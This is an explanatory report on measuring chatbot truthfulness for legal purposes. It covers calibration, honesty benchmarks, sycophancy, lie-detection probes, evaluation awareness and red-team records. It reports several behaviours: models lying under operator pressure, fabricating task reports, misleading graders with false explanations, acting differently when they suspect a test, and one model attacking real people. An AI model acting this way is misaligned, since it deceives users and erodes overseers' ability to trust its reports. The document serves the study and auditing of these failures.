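A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probability of an answer such as "B" directly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that these probabilities, after a simple rescaling, strongly predicted whether GPT-4o was right. When the answer is a whole sentence, the probability applies to the exact wording, so "You have 90 days" and "The deadline is 90 days" each have their own probability even though they make the same claim. To get a probability for the claim itself, testers can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true and read the probability of "true". Both methods require access to the token probabilities, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues note is often unavailable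 for commercial models.

A model can state its confidence as a percentage, but that figure is generated text and depends on how the tester asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Presenting it as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining. A calibration record therefore needs to include the exact wording used to ask for confidence, and a company that changes the wording should repeat the test.

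The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday and got three different wrong dates. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is true, because a chatbot that works from an outdated fare page will give the same wrong deadline every time. Repeating each question also multiplies the running cost.

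### The effect of post-training

Developers first train a model to predict text. Then, in post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. In 2023 OpenAI published charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated afterwards.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same in newer models. Post-training and the chat format raised the accuracy of Qwen3 30B on a standard test from 81.4 to 83.2 per cent, but also raised its expected calibration error from 0.04 to 0.14. Across all six models, calibration error rose by an average of 0.16. A developer that publishes calibration results from before post-training is therefore describing a model its customers don't use.

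*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to the fact that training improves what developers measure, which generally does not include calibration. Two experiments suggest that the problem is avoidable. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models rewarded only for correct answers became the most overconfident, while those given rewards based on the Brier score were well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on examples of correct answers restored calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded. Both experiments used small models, and the methods may work less well on the largest ones. Still, a developer that has never tried them would find it hard to argue that overconfidence is unavoidable.

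### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace much of the problem to the way developers grade their models. On most benchmarks a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Developers who choose and adjust their models to raise these scores therefore end up with models that guess.

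*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, compares two models on the SimpleQA benchmark. The model o4-mini got 20.6 per cent of the questions right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

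The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If p is the probability that the answer is right and L is the penalty, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set that threshold at a chosen confidence t, the tester uses a penalty of

L = t/(1 − t).

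The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent, and 9 for 90 per cent. (The 2025 version gives 2 for 75 per cent, which does not fit its formula.) With a penalty of 9, a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right loses a point on average by answering, and one that is 95 per cent likely to be right gains half a point.

A model trained only to predict text tends to make up answers about facts that appeared just once in its training data, as many people's birthdays do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

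### Whether models follow a threshold

A company's instruction that its chatbot answer only if it is at least 90 per cent sure would be poor evidence that the chatbot does so. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better never to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models almost never abstained, even when they stated considerable doubt and a wrong answer lost 100 points. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise reports that abstention barely changed with the penalty in 11 models.

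A chatbot that abstains often may not be following the threshold either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave small open models a threshold of 75 per cent, and they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

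Applying the threshold outside the model, with ordinary software that blocks any answer scoring below it, is safer. Wang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the losses on very hard questions, although the models still scored below zero on average. In Moon's tests, an external threshold could beat the models' own decisions when he had calibrated the scores on the same questions. When he calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, it did worse at the 75 per cent threshold than the added line. An airline should therefore calibrate on its own customers' questions rather than on general trivia.

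### What a filter removes

Selective answering means answering only when confidence is high enough, and it always involves a trade-off. If the airline in the first example blocks every answer at 50 per cent confidence, accuracy on the remaining answers rises from 65 to 80 per cent, but the airline withholds 25 correct answers from customers along with 25 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues tried a filter based on agreement. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the filter withheld the answer if the model classified the two replies as inconsistent. The table gives shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

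| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The filter removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models. Even after filtering, a quarter of GPT-5's answers were wrong. The questions were deliberately obscure, and a filter should remove less on ordinary ones.

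Conformal methods offer a mathematical guarantee for this kind of filter. Suppose the airline wants at least 90 per cent of its chatbot's answers to contain no false statement. Staff take 99 earlier questions and check every statement in the answers, each of which has a confidence score. For each answer, they find the lowest cut-off that would delete all the false statements. They then put the 99 cut-offs in order and choose the 90th. When the next customer asks a question, the software deletes every statement that scores at or below this cut-off. The cut-off that the new answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the chosen one is high enough. In general, with N checked answers and an accepted failure rate of α, the airline uses the cut-off in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

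probability that the filtered answer contains no false statement ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. It does not require the model to be accurate or its scores to be calibrated. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that exchangeability is a weaker condition than requiring the questions to be independent and to follow the same distribution. The condition still fails if customers start asking different questions, for example because of a strike. The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 questions that staff might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a worse filter.

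The guarantee does not limit how much the software deletes. A blank answer contains no false statement, so a system that deleted everything would pass. If the scores barely distinguish true statements from false ones, the cut-off has to be high and the software will delete most of the text. Deletion can also mislead. If the software keeps "you can claim the lower fare" and removes "unless you have already travelled", the customer is worse off than with the unfiltered answer. A company that relies on such a filter should record how much it removes and have someone read what is left.

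### When the average hides the dangerous answers

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 90 per cent confidence, and 900 are right.

| Subject | Answers at 90% confidence | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everything else | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The calibration error for the whole set is zero because slight underconfidence on ordinary questions cancels out severe overconfidence about doses. The 100 dose answers contain 40 errors. If dose answers were right 90 per cent of the time, a sample of that size would contain about ten errors and almost never more than 20, so chance does not plausibly explain the overconfidence.

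*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) illustrates the same problem with a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that standard recalibration reduced the average error but could leave large errors within subgroups. Conformal guarantees have the same weakness. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) notes that the result for one subject or user may differ significantly from the target. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) tested two methods on questions about inventions and landmarks. Both met the target on average, but only the one that adapts to the question came close to it within each category.

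The stricter requirement is multicalibration. For every group of answers g and every confidence level p,

share right among answers in g given at confidence p ≈ p.

Groups can overlap, so an answer about a child's dose of paracetamol would count towards the results for doses, for children and for painkillers. Each group needs enough tests of its own, as it does for an error rate. The company should also choose the groups before it sees the results, because otherwise it could keep regrouping the answers until no group showed bad results. It should start with the groups where a mistake would do the most harm.

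### What calibration is worth in court

Calibration supports trusting an answer only as far as the model's reported confidence. If answers at 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, the company has grounds to think that such an answer is probably right, but not to let its chatbot present it as certain. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence. That model is perfectly calibrated, but a company that passed its answers on to customers as fact would have no defence.

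Calibration evidence is most useful to a company that shows the model's confidence to the user. If Air Canada's chatbot had told Moffatt that it was only 70 per cent sure of the 90-day rule, it would have made a weaker claim that a good calibration record for fare questions could support. The displayed figure is also a statement about the system, so the company needs grounds for it. The pharmacy in the example could not honestly show 90 per cent beside a drug dose.

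Calibration also helps a company that withholds weak answers, if it can explain its threshold. One way to choose the threshold is to use the penalty formula. If a right answer is worth $2 to the user and a wrong one costs $50, the penalty is 25 times the reward, and answering is worthwhile only above about 96 per cent confidence. If a wrong answer costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 99.96 per cent. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set test penalties by real-world harm, because the harm depends on the application and the user. A deployer is better placed to try, since it knows what its chatbot is for. Even a rough calculation would give a court more reason to accept the threshold than an unexplained round number would.

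The same records can hurt a company that ignored them. Suppose the airline's log shows 55 per cent confidence for an answer that the chatbot stated as fact. A claimant could compare the log to the German documents in *Howard Marine*, which gave the barges' true capacity, but the owner's manager relied on a directory instead. In an American defamation case, the log might even help prove recklessness if the people responsible for the answer knew about the low score.

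The company's best reply would be that its raw confidence scores understate how often its answers are right. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. If earlier tests on fares had shown that answers logged at 55 per cent were right 97 per cent of the time, the score gave little reason for doubt. But the company can make this argument only if it ran those tests before the customer asked.

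Some companies may decide that it is safer not to calculate confidence. That might work under the ordinary burden of proof, because there would be no damaging log to find. Under a reverse onus, the company would have to defend the unqualified answer with its general error rate and explain why it had not used an easy way of spotting doubtful answers. It would do better to calculate confidence scores and act on them. Shirley Tamms, the seller who had heard that her floor was rotten, satisfied the judge because she got a second opinion. An airline's chatbot could likewise recheck the fare page, or pass the customer to a member of staff, whenever its confidence was low.

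## Honesty evaluations

Honesty evaluations measure how often a model's answer to a plain question changes when the model is following a company's instructions or talking to someone who hopes for a particular answer. For example, an airline's chatbot can answer 98 per cent of plain refund questions correctly in a test and still mislead many passengers in use, when both of these conditions apply.

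### Sincerity and competence

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people learn from being told things, ask whether a speaker is sincere and whether she is competent. In the 1990s Elizabeth Fricker described a trustworthy speaker as one who is both, meaning that she says what she believes and that what she believes on the subject is usually true. These two qualities correspond roughly to what *Truthful AI* calls being honest and undeluded.

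For a model, let s be the chance that a statement matches the model's belief, c the chance that the belief is true, and f the chance that an insincere statement happens to be true. Then

P(true) = s × c + (1 − s) × f.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement matches belief (s) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Belief is true (c) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Insincere statement is true anyway (f) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Statement is true | 0.89 | 0.79 |

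A model has little reason to say something it doesn't believe when it answers plain test questions, so an accuracy test would put Model B at about 98 per cent and Model A at about 90. A company that chose by accuracy would pick Model B, but its customers would get more true answers from Model A. Perfect knowledge would raise the share of true answers customers get from Model B to only 81 per cent, whereas perfect sincerity would raise it to 98.

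The formula assumes that the model is no more likely to be insincere when its beliefs are true than when they are false. In the worst case, every insincere statement replaces a true belief with a falsehood, and the share of true statements falls to s + c − 1. That is 0.89 for Model A and 0.78 for Model B, so the assumption hardly affects the totals. It matters more that s can vary by subject. A chatbot might be sincere about baggage but insincere about whether a cheaper fare exists.

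### The MASK benchmark

To estimate s, an evaluator needs evidence of the model's belief other than the statement in dispute. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take the belief to be whatever the model answers consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a falsehood. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of them unpublished. Each contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. The test has four steps:

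1. The evaluator asks about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, two indirect questions follow. If the answers conflict, the evaluator records that the model has no belief.
2. A different prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It might, for example, cast the model as the spokesperson of a politician who wants the poverty rate to look low.
3. Another AI model reads each reply and notes which answer it commits to. "Some people say" does not count as a commitment.
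4. Software compares the two answers. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. The software also compares the belief with the truth, which gives a separate accuracy score.

A model that says 13 per cent in both settings is therefore honest but inaccurate. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure the benchmark applies. The right-hand column below adds hypothetical business examples.

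| Pressure | What the prompt does | A business example |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Sets up a situation that favours denying a well-documented fact | A shop's chatbot has to promote a herbal remedy, and a customer asks if it cures flu |
| Facts in the instructions | Gives the model a fact privately and encourages a false account | A hotel's instructions mention building work but ask for descriptions of a quiet stay |
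| Doubling down | Asks about a falsehood the model has already stated | A customer questions a fee that the chatbot got wrong |
| Fabricated statistics | Invites false figures | A customer asks how many refund claims succeed |
| Continuations | Supplies a draft with falsehoods in it to continue | A landlord wants help finishing a listing that overstates a flat's size |
| Disinformation | Asks for misinformation outright | A user wants a post claiming that a rival's food is unsafe |

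In the last two examples, the user asked for the false text, and it deceives someone else. A reverse onus that covers what a system tells its users would mostly concern the other four, so a company that cites a MASK score should report the results separately for each kind of pressure.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is strong evidence against treating a high accuracy score as a sign of honesty, at least for models of that generation.

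People wrote the prompts to provoke lies, so the lie rates do not estimate how often these models misled ordinary users. The usual honesty score, 100 per cent minus the lie rate, also counts evasive answers as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 73.4 per cent, yet no model shown gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46 per cent of the examples. Claude therefore either avoided the question or had no consistent belief in over a quarter of the examples. The benchmark also does not count lies of omission, such as a hotel chatbot describing the pool but leaving out the building work.

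The automated grading is imperfect too. When people labelled 150 examples, they agreed with the automated grades 86.4 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. This agreement suggests that the test measures something real, but a gap of two or three points between models would mean little.

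Anthropic's September 2026 system card shows that a newer model can score worse on honesty than older ones. On 904 of the published MASK prompts, Claude Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. It more readily wrote false stories when the operator instructed it to, such as one claiming that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it described the claims as false but the request as "low-harm".

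When a company deploys such a model, the most likely source of pressure is the company's own instructions. A hotel could run a small version of MASK by asking its chatbot 100 questions about the rooms, first without the sales instructions and then with them, supplying the same facts both times. Any answer that changes from true to false is a warning. This would take an afternoon and, unlike the developer's score, would test the hotel's actual chatbot.

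### Pressure from the user

Customers can pressure a model without meaning to. For example, a passenger who writes "I can still claim this after the flight, right?" has suggested an answer. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users.

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI assistants give in when users doubt them. They asked factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. Models have changed a lot since then, but the method is still useful because a deployer can copy it. An airline could ask its assistant each refund question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong guess from the passenger, and count how many correct answers change.

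Such a change may not be insincere. The model may have treated the passenger's remark as evidence and revised its answer, which would be a failure of competence rather than honesty. MASK avoids this ambiguity by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. The passenger gets the wrong deadline either way, so an airline should count these errors even if it cannot classify them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that the results of its standard tests and a user trial had looked good, but that it had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had also said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Under a reverse onus, a claimant could use those remarks from the company's own files as evidence against it.

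### False reports about the model's own work

AI systems increasingly carry out tasks and then report on them. "I have cancelled your booking" is a factual statement that the customer usually cannot check until later.

For its September system card, Anthropic had AI investigators look for misleading behaviour by running about 4,100 investigations of each model, most containing many conversations. Graders scored each kind of behaviour on a scale up to ten. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims to have completed a task than earlier models, invented the contents of files and messages significantly less often, and was less sycophantic overall. The audit also covered important omissions, which MASK misses. However, the audit's scores combine how often a behaviour occurred with how serious it was, so they cannot serve as values of s in the formula.

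A different test in the same system card gave a much worse result. Anthropic set coding tasks in which the files already contained the solution, and checked whether the model told the user where its answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1 per cent of the time. The sample was small, and Anthropic could not statistically distinguish this rate from those of several earlier models. Even so, a company that cited only the improvement in false completion claims would give a very partial picture of the model's honesty.

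Such falsehoods can also fool evaluators. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a tentative study that peralice posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the newer Fable 5.2 seemed to take almost no forbidden shortcuts in most of the environments it describes. Some cases that the automatic grader had flagged looked at first like the grader's mistakes, because Fable's explanations sounded innocent. But the explanations were false. The numbers Fable described differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. An evaluator therefore has to compare a model's report with the work itself. For example, an airline can check the statement "I have cancelled your booking" against its reservation system.

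### Training a model to admit faults

Developers have also tried to get honest reports by asking for them separately. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer, listing the instructions it had been given and whether it had followed them. A grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it, including an admission of fault, could lower the reward for the main answer.

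The team then ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. A company could use confessions to decide which answers to withhold from customers or which ones its staff should check first.

But a confession can only reveal a fault the model detects. A chatbot that repeats an outdated deadline from the airline's fare page has followed its instructions, so it has nothing to confess. The 4.4 per cent figure also comes from tests OpenAI chose, so it may not hold for other tasks.

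### Lie detection from internal activations

As a model generates text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether a statement is deceptive. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained a simple probe on activations from Llama 3.3 70B as it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies in their tests when they set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

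Those figures look excellent, but lies may be rare when the system is deployed. Suppose it gives ten million answers a year and one in 1,000 is deceptive.

| | Deceptive answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 9,500 | 99,900 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 |

Fewer than one in ten of the flagged answers would be deceptive. The probe would still be useful, because staff could check about 109,000 answers instead of ten million. But a flag on a particular answer would give a claimant only weak evidence that the model had lied.

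Probes can also fail on new kinds of text. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that earlier probes, trained on plain true and false statements, did badly on similar statements containing "not". A company would therefore have to test a probe on text about the company's own subject. A deployer that uses the model only through the developer's service usually cannot see the activations that a probe reads.

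Anthropic has experimented with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that gives more detail than a score by translating a model's activations at a given point into a description in words. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a browser game and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. The tool's descriptions included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

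The case shows that a fabricated report can leave internal traces, but not how often that happens. Anthropic applied the tool mainly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and the descriptions are generated by a model and may be wrong. In this instance, the session record was enough to prove the fabrication because it showed that no simulation had been run.

### When a model notices the test

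All of this evidence is weaker if a model behaves better when it detects a test. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

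The 96 per cent is the rate of suspicion in one test. It does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96 per cent of cases, or that it is dishonest with customers. A little algebra separates the things a court would need to know. Let t be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and u the same share in real use. Let h₁ be its honesty rate when it suspects a test and h₀ its rate when it does not. If these two rates are the same in tests and in use, then

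honesty in tests − honesty in use = (t − u) × (h₁ − h₀).

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of test cases (t = 0.96) and 5 per cent of real ones (u = 0.05). Suppose also that it is honest 99 per cent of the time when it suspects a test (h₁ = 0.99) and 90 per cent of the time when it does not (h₀ = 0.90). It would then be honest 98.6 per cent of the time in testing and 90.5 per cent of the time in use. The two figures would be equal if its honesty did not depend on suspicion, or if it suspected a test equally often in testing and in use.

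AISI's figure implies that the test alone can establish little about an unsuspecting model, because only about 40 in 1,000 such cases would be free of suspicion. If the model behaved honestly in all 40, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of dishonesty when unsuspecting would be about 7 per cent. If all 1,000 cases had been free of suspicion and the model had behaved honestly in each, the bound would have been 0.3 per cent.

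Evidence on h₁ − h₀ is scarce. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this improved or worsened the model's behaviour. The direction is not obvious, because Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.1 included cases where the model apparently thought the setting was fake and misbehaved anyway.

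The study by peralice gives a rough measurement of how models' behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. In a task built to tempt models into a shortcut, adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from one task, chosen because an earlier study had suggested it would be revealing, and telling a model about a test differs from letting it guess. They are still a good reason not to assume that h₁ and h₀ are equal for Fable 5.2.

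One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal that a system is being tested. AISI's RealityTest checks whether systems admit to being AI. AISI based it on the ways real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. An airline has an easier task because it can reuse questions that passengers have sent. A question about a lost bag probably looks much less like a test than a staged chance to deceive someone, though the airline should check this.

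The company can also compare test results with live conversations. If staff check a random sample of each, covering the same mix of subjects, and find false answers at the same rate, the model's suspicion that it is being tested is probably not distorting the results much. The company can make this comparison only after release, and it needs enough conversations to reveal a difference.

Studying a model's internal activations can help before release. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the activations associated with test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some of its tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This approach comes closest to measuring h₁ − h₀ directly, but the tools can miss some awareness. In one long simulated conversation with a user in distress, Mythos 5.1's activations suggested that it suspected a graded exercise long before its written reasoning mentioned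 the possibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected awareness as a limitation of its assessment.

A court should give a failed honesty test more weight than a passed one, because a model that misled the user even when it might have been on its best behaviour gives real cause for concern. A developer could reply that the model thought the scene was fictional, but AISI's investigation of an incident in July 2026 suggests treating that excuse with caution. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning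 calls the setting simulated.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Some philosophers doubt that a language model believes anything, but there is evidence against this view. Ren and colleagues cite a model trained on Othello moves that developed an internal representation of the board. They also report that larger models pass their consistency checks more often, as one would expect if those models held more stable beliefs.

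In the same investigation, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A MASK-style test would treat the direct answer as the model's belief, but someone who watched its actions might infer the opposite. The word "belief" is misleading in such a case, since the model may have no single belief, only different responses to different prompts.

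A court can avoid deciding whether a model has beliefs by replacing "the model believes the deadline is 60 days" with "asked neutrally and repeatedly, the model answers 60 days". If accuracy tests show that such answers are right 98 per cent of the time, and a chatbot told a customer something different, there is reason to doubt what it told the customer. If the neutral answers conflict with each other, there is nothing to compare the chatbot's statement with, and the honesty score gives no support for trusting it. But English misrepresentation law requires the party to the contract to believe what the customer was told, and a model's consistent answers cannot substitute for that belief.

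### What an honesty score adds to an accuracy score

Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 10,000 questions, and for 1,000 of them the truth could lose the airline a sale. The chatbot's beliefs are right 98 per cent of the time on every subject. It is fully sincere on the other 9,000 questions, but on those 1,000 it behaves like Model B.

| Questions | Answers | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
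| Ordinary | 9,000 | 180 | 98% |
| Sale at stake | 1,000 | 206 | 79% |
| All | 10,000 | 386 | 96% |

More than half of the errors occur in a tenth of the answers, and they all favour the airline or occur where it has something to gain. A test with plain questions would not reveal this problem, and neither would the overall score on a realistic test.

If the airline scores the sales questions separately and tests the finished chatbot with its real instructions, it can measure the 79 per cent directly. It can then use an honesty test to find the cause. If the model answers correctly when asked plainly, correcting the fare page will not help, and the airline should check its sales instructions or ask the developer about the model's training. Knowing the cause also helps a court decide whether the airline or the developer had the evidence it needed to prevent the error.

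Honesty matters more where no one has a reference answer. An airline's model might report, "I searched all the flights and this was the cheapest." The airline cannot write a test question in advance for every such report, but it can check whether the model's reports match the logs across many tasks. A good record gives some grounds for trusting the next report. An honesty score would add almost nothing for questions about opening hours, where there is little pressure to say anything false.

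## Red-team records

Accuracy and honesty tests mostly use questions written in advance. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, and testers can use one answer to choose the next question. This makes them more likely to find false statements that nobody had thought to test for. But because they are looking for failures, their results don't show how often ordinary users get a false answer.

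### How the search works

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT by 80 clinicians, students and technical staff. Each team had at least one doctor and one computer specialist, and the organisers asked for prompts that a doctor might really use. Four versions of ChatGPT each answered the 376 prompts, giving 1,504 answers. Two medical students judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They found 20.1 per cent of the answers inappropriate, about half of those because of factual errors.

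One tester described a patient with breathing problems and asked GPT-3.5 for examples of people with similar symptoms. It listed celebrities, and most of its claims about their health were false. A few were true, so a reader would have had to check every name. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are out of date, but a company could run the same exercise today.

Software can do much of the red-teaming. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), one model read a passage and wrote questions designed to provoke errors, such as one with the false premise that the Normans came from southern France. A second model answered, and three others voted on whether the answer was faithful to the passage. A hotel could test its chatbot in a similar way by asking what time the free breakfast starts when breakfast isn't free. The paper's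 question-writing model never saw the answers, so it could not learn from them as a human tester would. In Anthropic's automated audits, the investigating model can adapt to the answers it gets, and it can also rewind a conversation and try something else.

An airline might give three people 50 hours each to find answers that contradict its fare rules. One should know the rules, one should have handled complaints and one should have experience of testing chatbots. Before they start, the airline should write down what counts as a failure and when the search will end, so that nobody can stop it early because the results look good. The testers should log every attempt, including those that found nothing. For a failure in a general-purpose assistant, the entry might look like this:

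| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Asks why a named councillor was suspended (she never was) |
| Answer | Full text, which invents an inquiry into her expenses |
| System | Model version, instructions, search tool off, date |
| Repeats | Similar accusation in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Severity | High, because it accuses a real person of misconduct |
| Fix | What changed, who approved it and when |
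| Retest | Old and new questions, results, date |

### What a found failure proves

The entry about the councillor shows that this version of the assistant can invent an accusation, but not how often it does so in normal use.

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. This rate depends on the testers' skill as well as the system, so a better team might succeed in 40 per cent of attempts where another succeeded in 20 per cent, even if the system has not changed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. Small samples also make results less precise. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* puts 30 prompts to each model, based on ten false claims, so a single answer changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

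When test questions are chosen at random rather than targeted at likely failures, finding one failure can be reassuring. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how well a result fits two possible error rates. Suppose a company asks its chatbot 520 random questions to judge whether it errs 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 200. The company should expect about five errors at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. By Kaur's formula, finding exactly one error is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate. If the choice is instead between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one error slightly favours the higher rate.

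### What an empty search proves

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found a fault that was there. Kaur's formula makes this precise. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole search reports a failure if the system has a serious fault, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the system is acceptable. After n independent searches that find nothing,

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

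The table starts from a 50 per cent chance of a fault and assumes one search that finds none. Kaur gives the first two pairs of rates as illustrations.

| Search | q₁ | q₀ | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and selective | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Reports failures in almost any system | 0.90 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.10 | 47% |

A hundred questions from one tester, each prompted by the last answer, amount to a single search. The rule of three therefore doesn't apply to 3,000 attempts of this kind, and a company that used it to claim an error rate below 0.1 per cent would badly overstate its evidence. An independent search has to start again with testers who haven't seen the first team's work.

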